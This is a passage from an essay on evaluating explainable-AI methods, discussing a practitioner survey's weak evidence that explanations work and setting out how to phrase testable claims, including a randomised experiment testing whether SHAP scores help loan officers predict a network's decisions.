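People who use explanations are more positive. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1 per cent said that the method had helped them significantly and another 32.4 per cent said moderately. Their answers deserve some weight, because someone who has used an explanation to find a fault in her own model knows that it helped her.

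Many respondents had little basis for judging whether their explanations were correct. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not tested correctness, and five of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. This is weak evidence, since the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would often match them too. Only four respondents had run a user study. Eight had not known which method to choose, and nine had not known how to set its parameters.

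The sample is also small, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked at universities, so it provides little evidence about loan officers or doctors. Although the survey is good evidence that people in the field value these methods, it is weak evidence that the methods work. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention earlier research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools they misunderstood and misused.

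### Writing a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague claim into a testable one. They start with the claim that units that respond to a particular feature are "the foundation" of how networks function. No result could refute this, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. A slightly better version predicts that researchers will find such units, but finding them would not show that they matter. A third version predicts that the network will make more mistakes if researchers switch the units off.

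The strongest version of an explanation predicts where mistakes will occur and how many. If units that respond to curves are necessary, switching them off should cause mistakes on round objects, and more of them for units that respond more selectively. It also includes a rival prediction that, if the network relies more on patterns spread across many units, removing those patterns should do greater damage.

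In XAI, the usual claim is something like "SHAP makes the network understandable to loan officers", which is about as vague as the claim about foundations. "Loan officers will find SHAP scores helpful" is better because it could turn out to be false, but officers who like the scores may still have a poor mental model. The bank could test this claim instead:

- Population: loan officers with at least a year's experience who have never worked with the bank's network.
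- Task: each officer studies 40 past applications together with the network's decisions. A day later, with no explanations in view, he predicts the network's decisions on 40 other past applications. The network was wrong about half of these, so he can't succeed just by knowing who repaid.
- Comparison: the bank assigns 250 officers at random to two equal groups. One group sees SHAP scores beside the applications it studies. The other studies the same applications and decisions for the same length of time, without scores.
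- Predicted effect: the officers who saw the scores will predict at least 5 percentage points more of the decisions correctly.
- Failing result: the claim fails if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies below 5 points, even if it also lies above zero. If the standard deviation of officers' scores is about 10 points, the interval will be just under 5 points wide. It can't then include both zero and 5, so nobody could dismiss a failure as inconclusive.
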